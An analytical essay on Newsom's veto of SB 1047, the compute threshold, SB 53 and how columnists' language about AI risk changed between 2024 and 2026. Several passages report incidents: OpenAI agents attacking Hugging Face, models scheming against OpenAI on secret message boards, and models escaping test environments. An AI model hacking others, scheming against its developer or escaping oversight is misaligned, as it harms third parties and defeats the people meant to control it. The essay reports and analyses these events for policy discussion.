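Newsom presented a choice between setting a threshold by cost and computation and evaluating "the system's actual risks", but SB 1047 did both. The threshold determined which developers had to test their models for danger, and the tests were supposed to determine how dangerous each model was. Doctors similarly offer cancer screening to everyone over a certain age, knowing that most of those people are healthy and that some younger people are not.

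A threshold like this can still be a bad one if it misses too many dangerous models. Newsom warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The best example is probably a model trained on DNA or protein sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen even though it took far less computing power to train than a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order therefore set two reporting thresholds, 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 1047 had no lower threshold for biology. Newsom had found a real gap, but the legislature could have closed it by adding a sentence to the bill.

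Small general-purpose models can also become dangerous through distillation, which is training a small model on a large one's outputs. Ashwinee Panda, whom thezvi quoted, expected distillation to give small models the ability to cause havoc, and so called Newsom's focus on size "remarkably prescient". A distilled model isn't a copy of the large one, so SB 1047's rules on derivatives probably wouldn't have covered it.

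The case for using computing power anyway is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Some of the bill's duties, such as protecting the model against theft, applied before training, when there was no finished model to test. Any replacement for the threshold would also have needed to work that early, and Newsom didn't suggest one.

### The 2026 evidence on computing power

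Better evidence on the size argument came in December 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies pace themselves using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post.

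SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not have applied to most of the Claude models released that year. Newsom was right that the threshold would soon be outdated.

The bill let the state revise the number, but only from 2027, and this probably wouldn't have helped. A model might use 8 × 10^25 operations and outperform anything that 10^26 operations could have produced in 2024. If 2 × 10^26 operations cost $150 million, as in the earlier example, that model's computing power would cost $60 million.

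| Rule | Is the model covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 text | Yes | It performs at least as well as a 2024 model above the threshold |
| SB 1047, final text | No | It is below both 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| SB 1047, final text, after the state lowers the operations threshold | No | It still costs less than $100 million |
| SB 53 | No | It is below 10^26 operations |

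The $100 million minimum was the provision that would have constrained the state, which could adjust it only for inflation. Because computing power tends to get cheaper, the minimum would have exempted larger and larger models over time. The performance test that legislators dropped in June 2024 was vague, but it was the only provision that could have kept up with more efficient training.

The table's last row is awkward for Newsom. A year after objecting to a threshold based on computation, he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model using the same 10^26 operations. He could say that a crude threshold does less damage in a lighter law. But it's hard to see why the threshold would give the public a false sense of security in SB 1047 and not in SB 53.

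Kaplan's disclosure supports the rest of Newsom's argument less strongly. Newsom was worried about small, specialised models, but Claude models are general-purpose and come from one of the leading AI companies. They are small only compared with the threshold. By the Assembly committee's June 2024 estimate, the model in the table would have taken about eight times as much computing power as any model from that time.

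"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, in which case SB 1047 could still have covered the models most likely to be dangerous. But if, as Nesov guesses, Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26. A fixed threshold could therefore cover the first model with a dangerous ability and miss equivalent models built soon afterwards.

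Kaplan doubted that any single measure would be enough. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different data and Anthropic did not run all the capability tests the same way.

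Anthropic proposed testing what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors, with independent evaluators who can see inside the companies. This fits Newsom's call to evaluate actual risks but not his call for rules based on where people use a system, because a company would do all of this testing on the model itself, whoever its customers were.

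### Too weak to sign?

The governor's office announced that the bill "falls short of providing a flexible, comprehensive solution" (Crouse, 2024, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). Many readers took this to mean that the bill was too weak, and replied that a gap in a law is a reason to broaden the law. Michael Cohen, quoted by thezvi, noted that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any point that the bill didn't go far enough, or signed it and extended it to smaller models later. A California governor can't rewrite a bill once it reaches his desk, but Newsom had already had seven months to ask for changes.

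Newsom's answer has to be that the bill would give people a false sense of security, because a law that deals with part of a danger is otherwise better than no law, unless it costs too much. Suppose large models account for half the risk of an AI catastrophe, and SB 1047 would have cut that half by a fifth. The total risk would then fall by a tenth. The bill would leave people less safe only if it made them so complacent about other models that the other half of the risk rose by more than a fifth. That could happen, for instance if legislators decided that they had dealt with AI and moved on, but Newsom offered no evidence that it would. The same worry applies to the more than a dozen AI bills he signed that month, none of which required developers to test for catastrophic risks.

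Critics also noticed that Newsom seemed to have changed his mind. thezvi recalled that he had just worried about a chilling effect on "the little guy", and was now objecting that the bill left the little guy out. Kelsey Piper of Vox doubted that a single person in California believed his explanation. She thought some arguments against the bill were reasonable, but not this one, because exempting cheaper models keeps it easy to start a company.

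Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". But Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Newsom's letter had criticised the bill for exempting small models, an exemption legislators had used as a rough way to exempt small companies.

Newsom's objections are consistent if he thought the bill would slow innovation at large companies while improving safety less than its supporters expected, because some of the danger lay elsewhere. A wider bill might then have been even worse, since it would have slowed innovation more. This is a respectable argument, but it depends on how much the bill would have slowed innovation, which Newsom addressed only with a phrase about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public.

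thezvi looked for those costs in share prices. If SB 1047 threatened the AI industry, shares in companies like Nvidia should have risen when its chances collapsed on September 17, and again after the veto. He found no substantial movement either time. This is a clever test but not a sensitive one. If the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 5 percent, a 26-point fall in its chances should have raised the share price by 1.3 percent, and Nvidia often moved more than that on an ordinary day. The test is decent evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have crippled the industry. It can't rule out a moderate cost, or harm to startups that nobody trades on a stock exchange.

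Newsom had just shown that he was willing to regulate small developers by signing AB 2013, which has no size threshold and requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. thezvi noted that it would also apply to open models and to people who modify them. Publishing a summary is much less work than SB 1047's tests and audits, so signing AB 2013 is only weak evidence that Newsom would have signed a wider safety bill.

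### Where people use a model

Newsom complained that the bill ignored whether people use a system "in high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A small model may help run an electrical grid or handle medical records, while a large one answers shop customers' questions. Newsom was right if the worry is accidents or unfair decisions, because the setting then matters more than the model's size.

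The setting in which a model is used matters much less for deliberate attacks, because the attacker chooses it. The same large model that helps customers return shoes can help someone plan an attack on the grid, and a rule for grid operators won't prevent that. thezvi made much the same objection, which also applies to Ng's proposal to regulate applications.

Newsom also wrote that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions", as long as a large system performs them. This is misleading. SB 1047 would have required the developer to test the model and put safeguards in place, but it had no separate standard for customer service, and a shop using the model for that purpose would have had no duties. A law that regulated AI by how it is used might well have given the shop some.

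Andrew Ng responded to the veto in his newsletter with "We won", and repeated that the bill was wrong to regulate a technology instead of its applications. Dean Ball had also opposed the bill, but he was much more worried about what might replace it. He pointed out that Newsom had already issued an executive order requiring would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Ball feared that governments were moving, without much thought, toward requiring similar paperwork from everyone.

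thezvi, who had supported the bill, agreed with him. He expected rules on use to become an ever longer list of things that businesses must make sure their AI does or doesn't do, often without the forgiving standard of reasonable care. Small companies and universities, which SB 1047 exempted, would then be hit hardest. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, predicted that the bill's opponents would regret rejecting a narrow law when they had the chance.

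They have had little reason to regret it on catastrophic risk, because SB 53 applies to developers of large models and requires less of them than SB 1047 would have. Ball's warning looks stronger outside catastrophic risk. Colorado's law on AI in lending and insurance is the kind of rule Newsom seemed to prefer, and legislators there postponed it after failing to agree on how to fix it.

### What evidence would have been enough?

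Newsom insisted that a law be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't explain the phrase, which presumably means studying how fast models are improving and where that leads. He pointed to guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing and to his own agencies' study of threats to critical infrastructure.

Other writers liked this part of the message or had similar concerns. John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, hoped for safety policies based on research. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, used her column in Communications of the ACM to relay Lofgren's objection that federal testing procedures weren't ready.

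Newsom can consistently demand evidence and refuse to wait for a catastrophe only if the evidence can come from something milder, such as safety tests and near misses. The reply to Ball, that SB 1047 would have produced some of this evidence, therefore also applies to Newsom. His argument supports the bill's provisions on testing and incident reports but not those that assumed people already knew how to make models safe, and he had to accept or reject the bill as a whole.

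Newsom was also relying on a federal effort that the next president could end. Trump repealed Biden's executive order, as thezvi had warned he might, and his administration later renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". But a law can be unworkable even when there is strong evidence of the harm it addresses. One of those bills, AB 2839, dealt with election deepfakes, which nobody considered hypothetical. Three days after the veto, a federal judge blocked most of it because it probably violated the right to free speech.

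Tino Cuéllar, another of the three experts Newsom named that day, later helped write GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published. He and his coauthors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. That is a good reason to pass a modest law before much evidence is available, and it would have been a good reason to keep SB 1047's reporting rules.

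But a reporting law helps only if it covers the right events. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state decided the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

### Did Newsom mean what he wrote?

Much of the reaction was about Newsom's motives. thezvi suggested that he was worried about the industry, had given in to lobbyists, or was thinking about running for president. Garrison Lovely blamed the industry's fear of liability. But Steven Greenhut, writing in The American Spectator, praised Newsom for using his veto intelligently and was glad that the state would not get another bureaucracy.

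Ball was the only person thezvi found who thought Newsom meant at least some of what he wrote, namely that he wanted to regulate AI more in future. Ball also suspected that Newsom had announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice, but Newsom's deadline was the next day, so he had few other times to choose from.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly took the veto message at face value. He thought the core of the bill was making developers write serious safety policies and having some way to check that they followed them, and called it "welcome news" that Newsom shared this view. thezvi considered this good diplomacy. Clark's response also reminded Newsom of what he had conceded, which was probably more useful to Anthropic than accusing him of lying. Wiener was less diplomatic, writing that companies building an extremely powerful technology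 now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. He overlooked the negligence law that already applied to them. Dan Hendrycks acknowledged that law and took some comfort in thinking the debate had made developers more aware of it.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether the bill's supporters should next join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation behind one large AI bill. Ball thought this could work, but hoped they wouldn't do it, because AI safety would then become "just another generic left-wing cause". He wrote that most people in the movement were optimistic about technology and sceptical of heavy state intervention, so they had more in common with him than with those groups. thezvi agreed. But a small group of technology optimists may never have enough votes to pass anything, as thezvi partly acknowledged when he wrote that ordinary liberals and conservatives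 far outnumber them.

Newsom gave his critics more material two years later. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented the recommendations in November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to limit AI systems that design their own successors. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down immediately, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to ask a court. The headline of LAist's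 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) used the phrase "kill switch," which Li had used to warn against the bill.

Newsom's later proposal to set standards for every developer matches his complaint in 2024 that the bill covered only the largest models, so thezvi may have been too quick to dismiss that complaint as an excuse. His proposal for independent testing during training matches it less well, because the testing would apply long before anyone has decided where to use the model. But Newsom may also have changed his mind, since by then AI models had escaped their test environments in dozens of incidents. thezvi had written in 2024 that incidents might change Newsom's political incentives. The later proposals are therefore poor evidence of whether Newsom would have signed a stronger bill before the incidents.

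## Did the fight change how columnists write about AI risk?

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. Two years later, his government proposed letting the state shut down AI models in an emergency. Columnists argued about the bill for months, so the debate may also have changed how they write about AI risk.

Here, a columnist's vocabulary counts as changed if the columnist uses different words for the danger, the remedy, or whoever must carry out the remedy. An example would be calling AI catastrophe "science fiction" in 2024 and a public-safety problem in 2026. Writing "critical harm" in 2024 only because the term was in the bill would not count, since columnists borrow a bill's terms while it is pending and drop them when it dies. Even a lasting change could have another cause, because AI itself changed a great deal in those two years.

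### What researchers have counted

Several research teams have counted the risks that appear in news coverage of AI. None of the studies described here analyzed coverage of SB 1047 separately, and most of their samples ended before the veto.

The most useful American figures come from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. On a test sample of 300 harms, the model's sorting agreed well with the researchers' own. The model found harms in 12,385 articles, 7,893 of them American.

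Economic, social and environmental harms, including lost jobs, appeared in 37.3 percent of the American articles. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 31.1 percent, discrimination and toxic content in 20.2 percent, failures and dangers of AI systems themselves in 20.0 percent, and misinformation in 19.5 percent. An article could count in more than one category.

These figures pool almost three years, so a change in the last two months of the fight would hardly affect them. The American articles average about 230 a month. If SB 1047 had doubled the share about dangerous AI systems from 20 to 40 percent in August and September 2024, it would have added roughly 90 articles to the category and raised its share for the whole period by about one percentage point. The sample also ends a month after the veto, so it could not show whether a change lasted.

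The categories don't match the bill either. "Misuse" covered both cyberattacks and complaints in right-leaning outlets that the government was using AI to push a leftist agenda. Very few articles in left-leaning outlets mentioned AI helping terrorists with biological weapons, one of the bill's main concerns. The category for AI systems themselves combined extinction with chatbots whose guardrails are easy to break. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about weak guardrails.

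The same three researchers used different categories in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period. Existential risk had its own category there and ranked fifth of six, ahead of only environmental risk. How prominent extinction risk appears in the news therefore depends partly on how researchers categorize it.

Other studies mainly show what coverage was like before the fight. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) analysed 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers in the year before generative AI took off. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* described a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. That study ended in September 2023 and found more doubt about AI's future than critics of media hype had assumed.

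*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) is closest in design to what a study of SB 1047 would need, because it compares coverage before and after an event. The researchers counted how often sentences about AI described different types of situation. After ChatGPT's release, they found a huge increase in coverage and a larger share of sentences containing quotations and comments. They warned that such counts can't establish what caused a change, which would also be true of word counts before and after SB 1047.

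In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024, the months around the bill's introduction. Sixty-seven percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The word "chatbot" or "chatbots" appeared 180 times, while "large language models" and "natural language processing" appeared fewer than 20 times. These were news articles, so they don't show what columnists wrote, but columnists read the news, and much of what they learned about AI that spring would have come from the industry.

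### Three writers before, during and after the bill

The large studies can't answer the question, so the alternative is to read a few writers closely. Dean Ball, Steven Greenhut and Casey Newton all wrote about AI policy before the bill's last months, commented on SB 1047, and were still writing about AI in 2025 or later.

Ball's pieces are *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, *What Comes After SB 1047?* (published the day after the veto), and his 2026 essay *2023*. Greenhut's are Reason's *Don't Expect Government To Save You From the Terminator* (his September 2024 column on SB 1047) and *Finally an Intelligent Human Approach To AI* (written under the second Trump administration). Newton's first and last pieces are Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, from November 2023, and *Superintelligence is a dragon*, from August 2026. His words on SB 1047 come second-hand from the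 Columbia Journalism Review.

| Writer and date | The danger | The remedy | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, February 2024 | "Hazardous capability", quoted from the bill; harms that are "already illegal" | The "precautionary principle" | All developers, including startups and open-source projects |
| Ball, September 2024 | "Catastrophic risk"; "the trajectory of AI" | Perhaps separate rules on audits, whistleblowers and transparency | "Frontier" labs |
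| Ball, 2026 | Misuse that may be "catastrophic"; extinction "highly unlikely" | No pauses or bans | Developers have some responsibility |
| Greenhut, earlier column | Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films | Strict limits on the government's own use of AI | Government |
| Greenhut, September 2024 | A "fictional catastrophe" | A "kill switch" and "another bureaucracy" | Startups above all |
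| Greenhut, 2025 or later | Damage from "heavy-handed" regulation | A "hands-off stance" | Government, by holding back |
| Newton, November 2023 | "Existential risks" and "nearer-term harms" | Testing; extra scrutiny above 10^26 operations | Makers of the largest models |
| Newton, August 2024 | Harm that someone does with AI | Blame the AI or blame its user | Developer or user |
| Newton, August 2026 | Loss of control; an engineered pandemic; a catastrophic cyberattack | "Caution and control" | The leading AI companies |

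Greenhut's writing changed least. In the *Terminator* column he wrote that politicians would always be several steps behind technology, and he made much the same point about SB 1047. In *Will California Outsmart AI?*, written while California's legislation was in a hearing, he thought AI was more likely than the lawmakers to come out ahead. His later columns open with the state's power more than its ignorance. *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules* begins with the "California Effect", the tendency of rules in such a large market to become the national standard, but he had already complained in 2024 that one progressive legislature would be deciding for everyone.

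*Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, an undated column, opens with a modest danger. An AI summary had listed the columnist among the opponents of new housing, though his views are close to those of its supporters. He advised readers to check what AI tells them.

Newton's writing about AI risk changed the most. In November 2023 he was relieved that an international summit on AI safety had not turned into "far-out debates" about existential risk. He explained the industry's argument by comparing AI to a hammer. If hammers were new, critics might want buyers to get a licence, while the industry would prefer to sell hammers freely and let the police deal with people who hit each other. Newton called this analogy "entirely too glib", but he gave the argument a fair hearing.

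By August 2026, Newton was comparing superintelligence to a dragon. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had published a manifesto arguing that the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone, because people with competing interests keep each other in check. Newton replied that this doesn't protect against harms that society can't learn from and fix afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. The 2024 argument over open models was much the same, but Newton now thought control of AI was "no longer a theoretical question".

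Newton used the hammer to paraphrase other people's argument and the dragon to make his own, so comparing the two images exaggerates how much his view changed. He had favoured some regulation all along, but he went from treating loss of control as a distraction to treating it as a present problem. He attributed the change to the news that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company on secret message boards, and didn't mention SB 1047.

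### Ball's three positions

Ball's case is harder to judge. In February 2024 he asked whether Apple could guarantee that nobody would cause substantial harm with a MacBook it had not yet built. He predicted that if the bill applied to any model distributed in California, it would probably end America's leadership in AI. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he called a later version of the bill "purgatory for open models" and complained of "rule by bureaucratic fiat" because it demanded safety standards that didn't exist.

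The day after the veto, he suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and asked whether there should be audits for frontier models, protection for whistleblowers, or "transparency requirements of some kind on the labs". He thought something sensible would emerge if the AI safety community made a serious effort on any one of these.

In his 2026 essay, Ball explains why he isn't a "doomer", someone who expects AI to wipe out or enslave humanity. He strongly suspects that people will build machines smarter than themselves within ten years. But he doubts that such a machine could take over the world, because intelligence isn't the only thing that limits what anyone can do. If a dry planet with mountains were about to get rain, he thinks no AI, however clever, could work out exactly where the rivers would run in 50 years any faster than by waiting 50 years. Economies and living cells are also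 complex systems, so learning how they behave takes experiments, which require time and money. Some knowledge isn't written down either, and no single employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC knows everything about how the company makes chips.

Ball says he too would support a ban on AI development if he believed an AI could go from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery overnight. So he and the doomers disagree mostly about a factual question, how fast knowledge can grow. But his argument works better against a sudden takeover than a gradual one. He also wants automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments at once, which would loosen the limit on knowledge growth he relies on.

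In the essay, Ball also explains why he isn't an "anti-doomer" either. He expects malicious use of AI to cause harms, "some of which might very well be catastrophic". He criticises people who deny any risk that sounds exotic, especially one that developers might have a duty to reduce. SB 1047 was largely about catastrophic misuse, so Ball now sounds closer to the bill's supporters on the danger than he did in February 2024, though that doesn't mean he accepts their remedy.

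By his own account, the fight didn't cause this. He presents the essay as the view he formed on walks around Stanford in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. People often misremember their old opinions as closer to their current ones, and in 2024 he called parts of the bill science fiction. But he also said then that new evidence would change his mind, and plenty had appeared by 2026.

### From liability to transparency

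The clearest change after the veto was in how people described the remedy for AI risk. In 2024 they argued about liability, perjury, kill switches and reasonable care, but in 2025 the common word was "transparency".

Newsom had already used the word "transparency" in his veto message to praise the other AI bills he had signed, and thezvi replied that SB 1047 had been "centrally a transparency bill". That fairly described one part of SB 1047, the duty to publish safety protocols, which became the centre of SB 53.

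The link between the two was the working group on frontier models that Newsom set up after the veto, which Fei-Fei Li co-led. In its June 2025 report, according to KQED, the group called on lawmakers to require transparency and protect whistleblowers, and said California had a "responsibility" to ensure that generative AI is safe. These proposals fitted Newsom's demand for evidence-based rules and didn't require anyone to settle how dangerous the models were.

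Wiener's office adopted this language. Its 2024 press release on SB 1047, on the California State Senate website, quoted a sponsor who wanted to "hold Big Tech accountable" for its unchecked power. A year later, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the office promoted SB 53 as "the nation's first transparency requirements for safety plans" on the most advanced models, and stressed that the bill followed the experts' recommendations. Yet Wiener told Lawfare that SB 1047 was the "first version" of his AI safety bill, so he evidently saw the two bills as one project.

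The table shows how much of the first version survived.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the danger | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Smallest harm that counts | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or sooner if there is imminent danger |
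| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Identity checks on big cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Maximum first penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, so at least $10 million | $1 million |

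California kept most of the provisions that produce information and dropped most that could stop a release or cost a developer a lot of money, so "transparency" was a reasonably accurate name for the new law. New York's frontier model law, signed that December, followed the same pattern but kept SB 1047's 72-hour deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls both states' laws "transparency-centered".

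"Trust but verify" fits SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, better than SB 53, which he signed, because SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and SB 53 doesn't. Ronald Reagan made the phrase famous during nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union, where verifying meant that each side inspected the other's missile sites. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* nevertheless uses it for SB 53. It also objects that publishing detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, which is a reasonable worry about any disclosure law.

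### How opinion writers treated SB 53

Opinion writers mostly compared the new bill, SB 53, with SB 1047. In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, published three days before the legislature passed SB 53, Albergotti (2025), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, called the bill "more modest" and its predecessor "more punitive". He added that AI companies still opposed it as the first step down a slippery slope. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described "the ghost of SB 1047" living on in a "watered-down" bill. It also quoted Ball, a recently departed White House adviser on AI, who put the chance of SB 53 becoming law by the end of September at about 75 percent. Newsom signed it on September 29.

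The slippery-slope argument was a change for opponents. In 2024 they had mostly attacked what SB 1047 required, or what they thought it required. SB 53 required much less, so it made sense to attack what might come after it. Later events give the argument some support. In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Albergotti (2026) wrote about a new California law on "Independent Verification Organizations", which can test frontier models before release. This time he objected that such laws go out of date almost immediately. Outside testing had thus returned to California law within a year, under a new name. But a later legislature could have passed that law without SB 53, and the incidents of summer 2026 gave it a good reason to.

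Some opponents continued to misdescribe the legislation. In *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor*, the R Street Institute praised Newsom's "forbearance" in vetoing SB 1047 and claimed that SB 53 gives state agencies "broad authority to unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe". In fact, developers assess their own models, and no agency has to approve a release. The institute's other article, on trade secrets, correctly described SB 53 as a disclosure law. The label "transparency" evidently didn't stop people from reading SB 53 as a licensing system, just as "reasonable care" hadn't stopped them from reading SB 1047 that way in 2024.

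Supporters of regulation also picked up the law's new terms. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, from December 2025, put "catastrophic risk" in quotation marks and gave SB 53's definition of it, as columnists had done with "critical harm" the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* still explained what a frontier model was, which suggests that the fight had taught the public little of this vocabulary by late 2025.

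### What columnists worried about in 2026

By 2026 some columnists were writing about job losses from AI, a danger that SB 1047 had never covered. In February, a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) warned about AI "wiping out millions of jobs" and cited a sharp drop in the hiring of entry-level programmers. The paper had already run a newsletter arguing that America needed an anti-AI party. In May, Bloomberg's Smith (2026) wrote in *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI* that AI was starting to upend Americans' lives and livelihoods, leaving Newsom, a probable candidate for president, on a "very fine political line" between the AI companies and the voters.

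The category that includes lost jobs was already the largest in American coverage from 2022 to 2024. SB 1047 may have drawn attention to bioweapons and power grids for a few months before some writers returned to the economic worries that had been common earlier.

Talk of mass death also came back. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport, a computer scientist and author, responded to several Anthropic employees who had announced online that AI could kill billions of people within a few years. He reported a "tsunami of media attention". Newport denied that Anthropic or OpenAI could build superintelligence, but argued that the attempt could still do harm. He and the employees were arguing about the kind of danger that supporters of SB 1047 had mostly stopped mentioning in 2024, when they wrote about critical harm instead of extinction. That change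 of wording had helped the bill win votes.

The change had also begun before the bill. At the summit Newton wrote about in November 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist who had called for a pause in AI development, said that people worried about existential risk needed to support those warning about immediate harms, to win them as allies. President Biden's order that week likewise dealt with weapons, fake media and discrimination. Wiener introduced SB 1047 three months later. The bill's definition of critical harm probably reflected this change more than caused it.

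When SB 1047 came up again in 2026, it was often in news reports about rogue AI agents and Newsom's response to them.

### Other explanations for the changes

The words that disappeared fastest were statutory terms from the bill, such as "critical harm" and "covered model", which columnists had little reason to use once the bill was dead. Newton's 2026 column discusses pandemics and cyberattacks without mentioning critical harm. "Frontier model" had a better chance of surviving because SB 53 uses it too. Piper (2024) put "frontier models" in quotation marks in a July introduction to an interview with Wiener, and Ball did the same with "frontier" in his posts that year.

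National politics also changed the subject of columns on AI regulation. In 2024 the bill's best-known opponents included Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi, and a writer's view of it was hard to guess from their party. Then President Trump took office and came out against state regulation. Greenhut praised his administration's approach. In the Los Angeles Times, *California's first partner pushes to regulate AI* (Chabria, 2025) set the governor's wife and her allies, many of them mothers, against Trump and the "tech bros". According to Albergotti, the White House saw SB 53 as another reason to block state AI laws. These writers would probably have written about the conflict between California and Washington even without SB 1047.

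New incidents best explain why columnists now describe the danger differently. Newton said so himself, and the timing fits. In 2024, for example, "kill switch" was mainly an opponents' phrase, which Li used as a warning and Greenhut as a joke. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models. Platformer reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued for it by pointing to models that were already hacking other companies. These were closed models that had got out of their developer's control, so he didn't need to win the old argument about what a shutdown rule would do to open-source software.

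Incidents can't explain the use of the word "transparency", however. Ball raised it the day after the veto, Newsom's working group recommended it in June 2025, and the legislature passed SB 53 that September, all well before the Hugging Face attack. This is the best evidence that the fight had a lasting effect on anyone's vocabulary. The connection is plausible because the veto led to the working group, whose report led to a law that columnists then had to describe. But the columnists may have adopted the legislature's language without changing their minds. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, the question of who should pay for the damage became news again, as it had been in 2024.

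The choice of writers also matters, because a set that included Kelsey Piper of Vox, Kevin Roose of the New York Times or Parmy Olson of Bloomberg might have looked quite different. Two of the three writers here opposed SB 1047, and each of them had his own reasons to change or not. Greenhut works for an organisation that campaigns against regulation. Ball worked in the White House, and by 2026 he was objecting publicly to some of the government's actions against AI companies. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which Newton disclosed at the top of a column attacking one of its competitors.

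A better test would count the words many more columnists used each month from October 2024 to June 2026, after the veto and before the Hugging Face attack. If "transparency" stayed common in months when no transparency bill was pending, columnists were probably doing more than repeating a bill's wording. If they used it mainly in September 2025, they were just reporting on SB 53.
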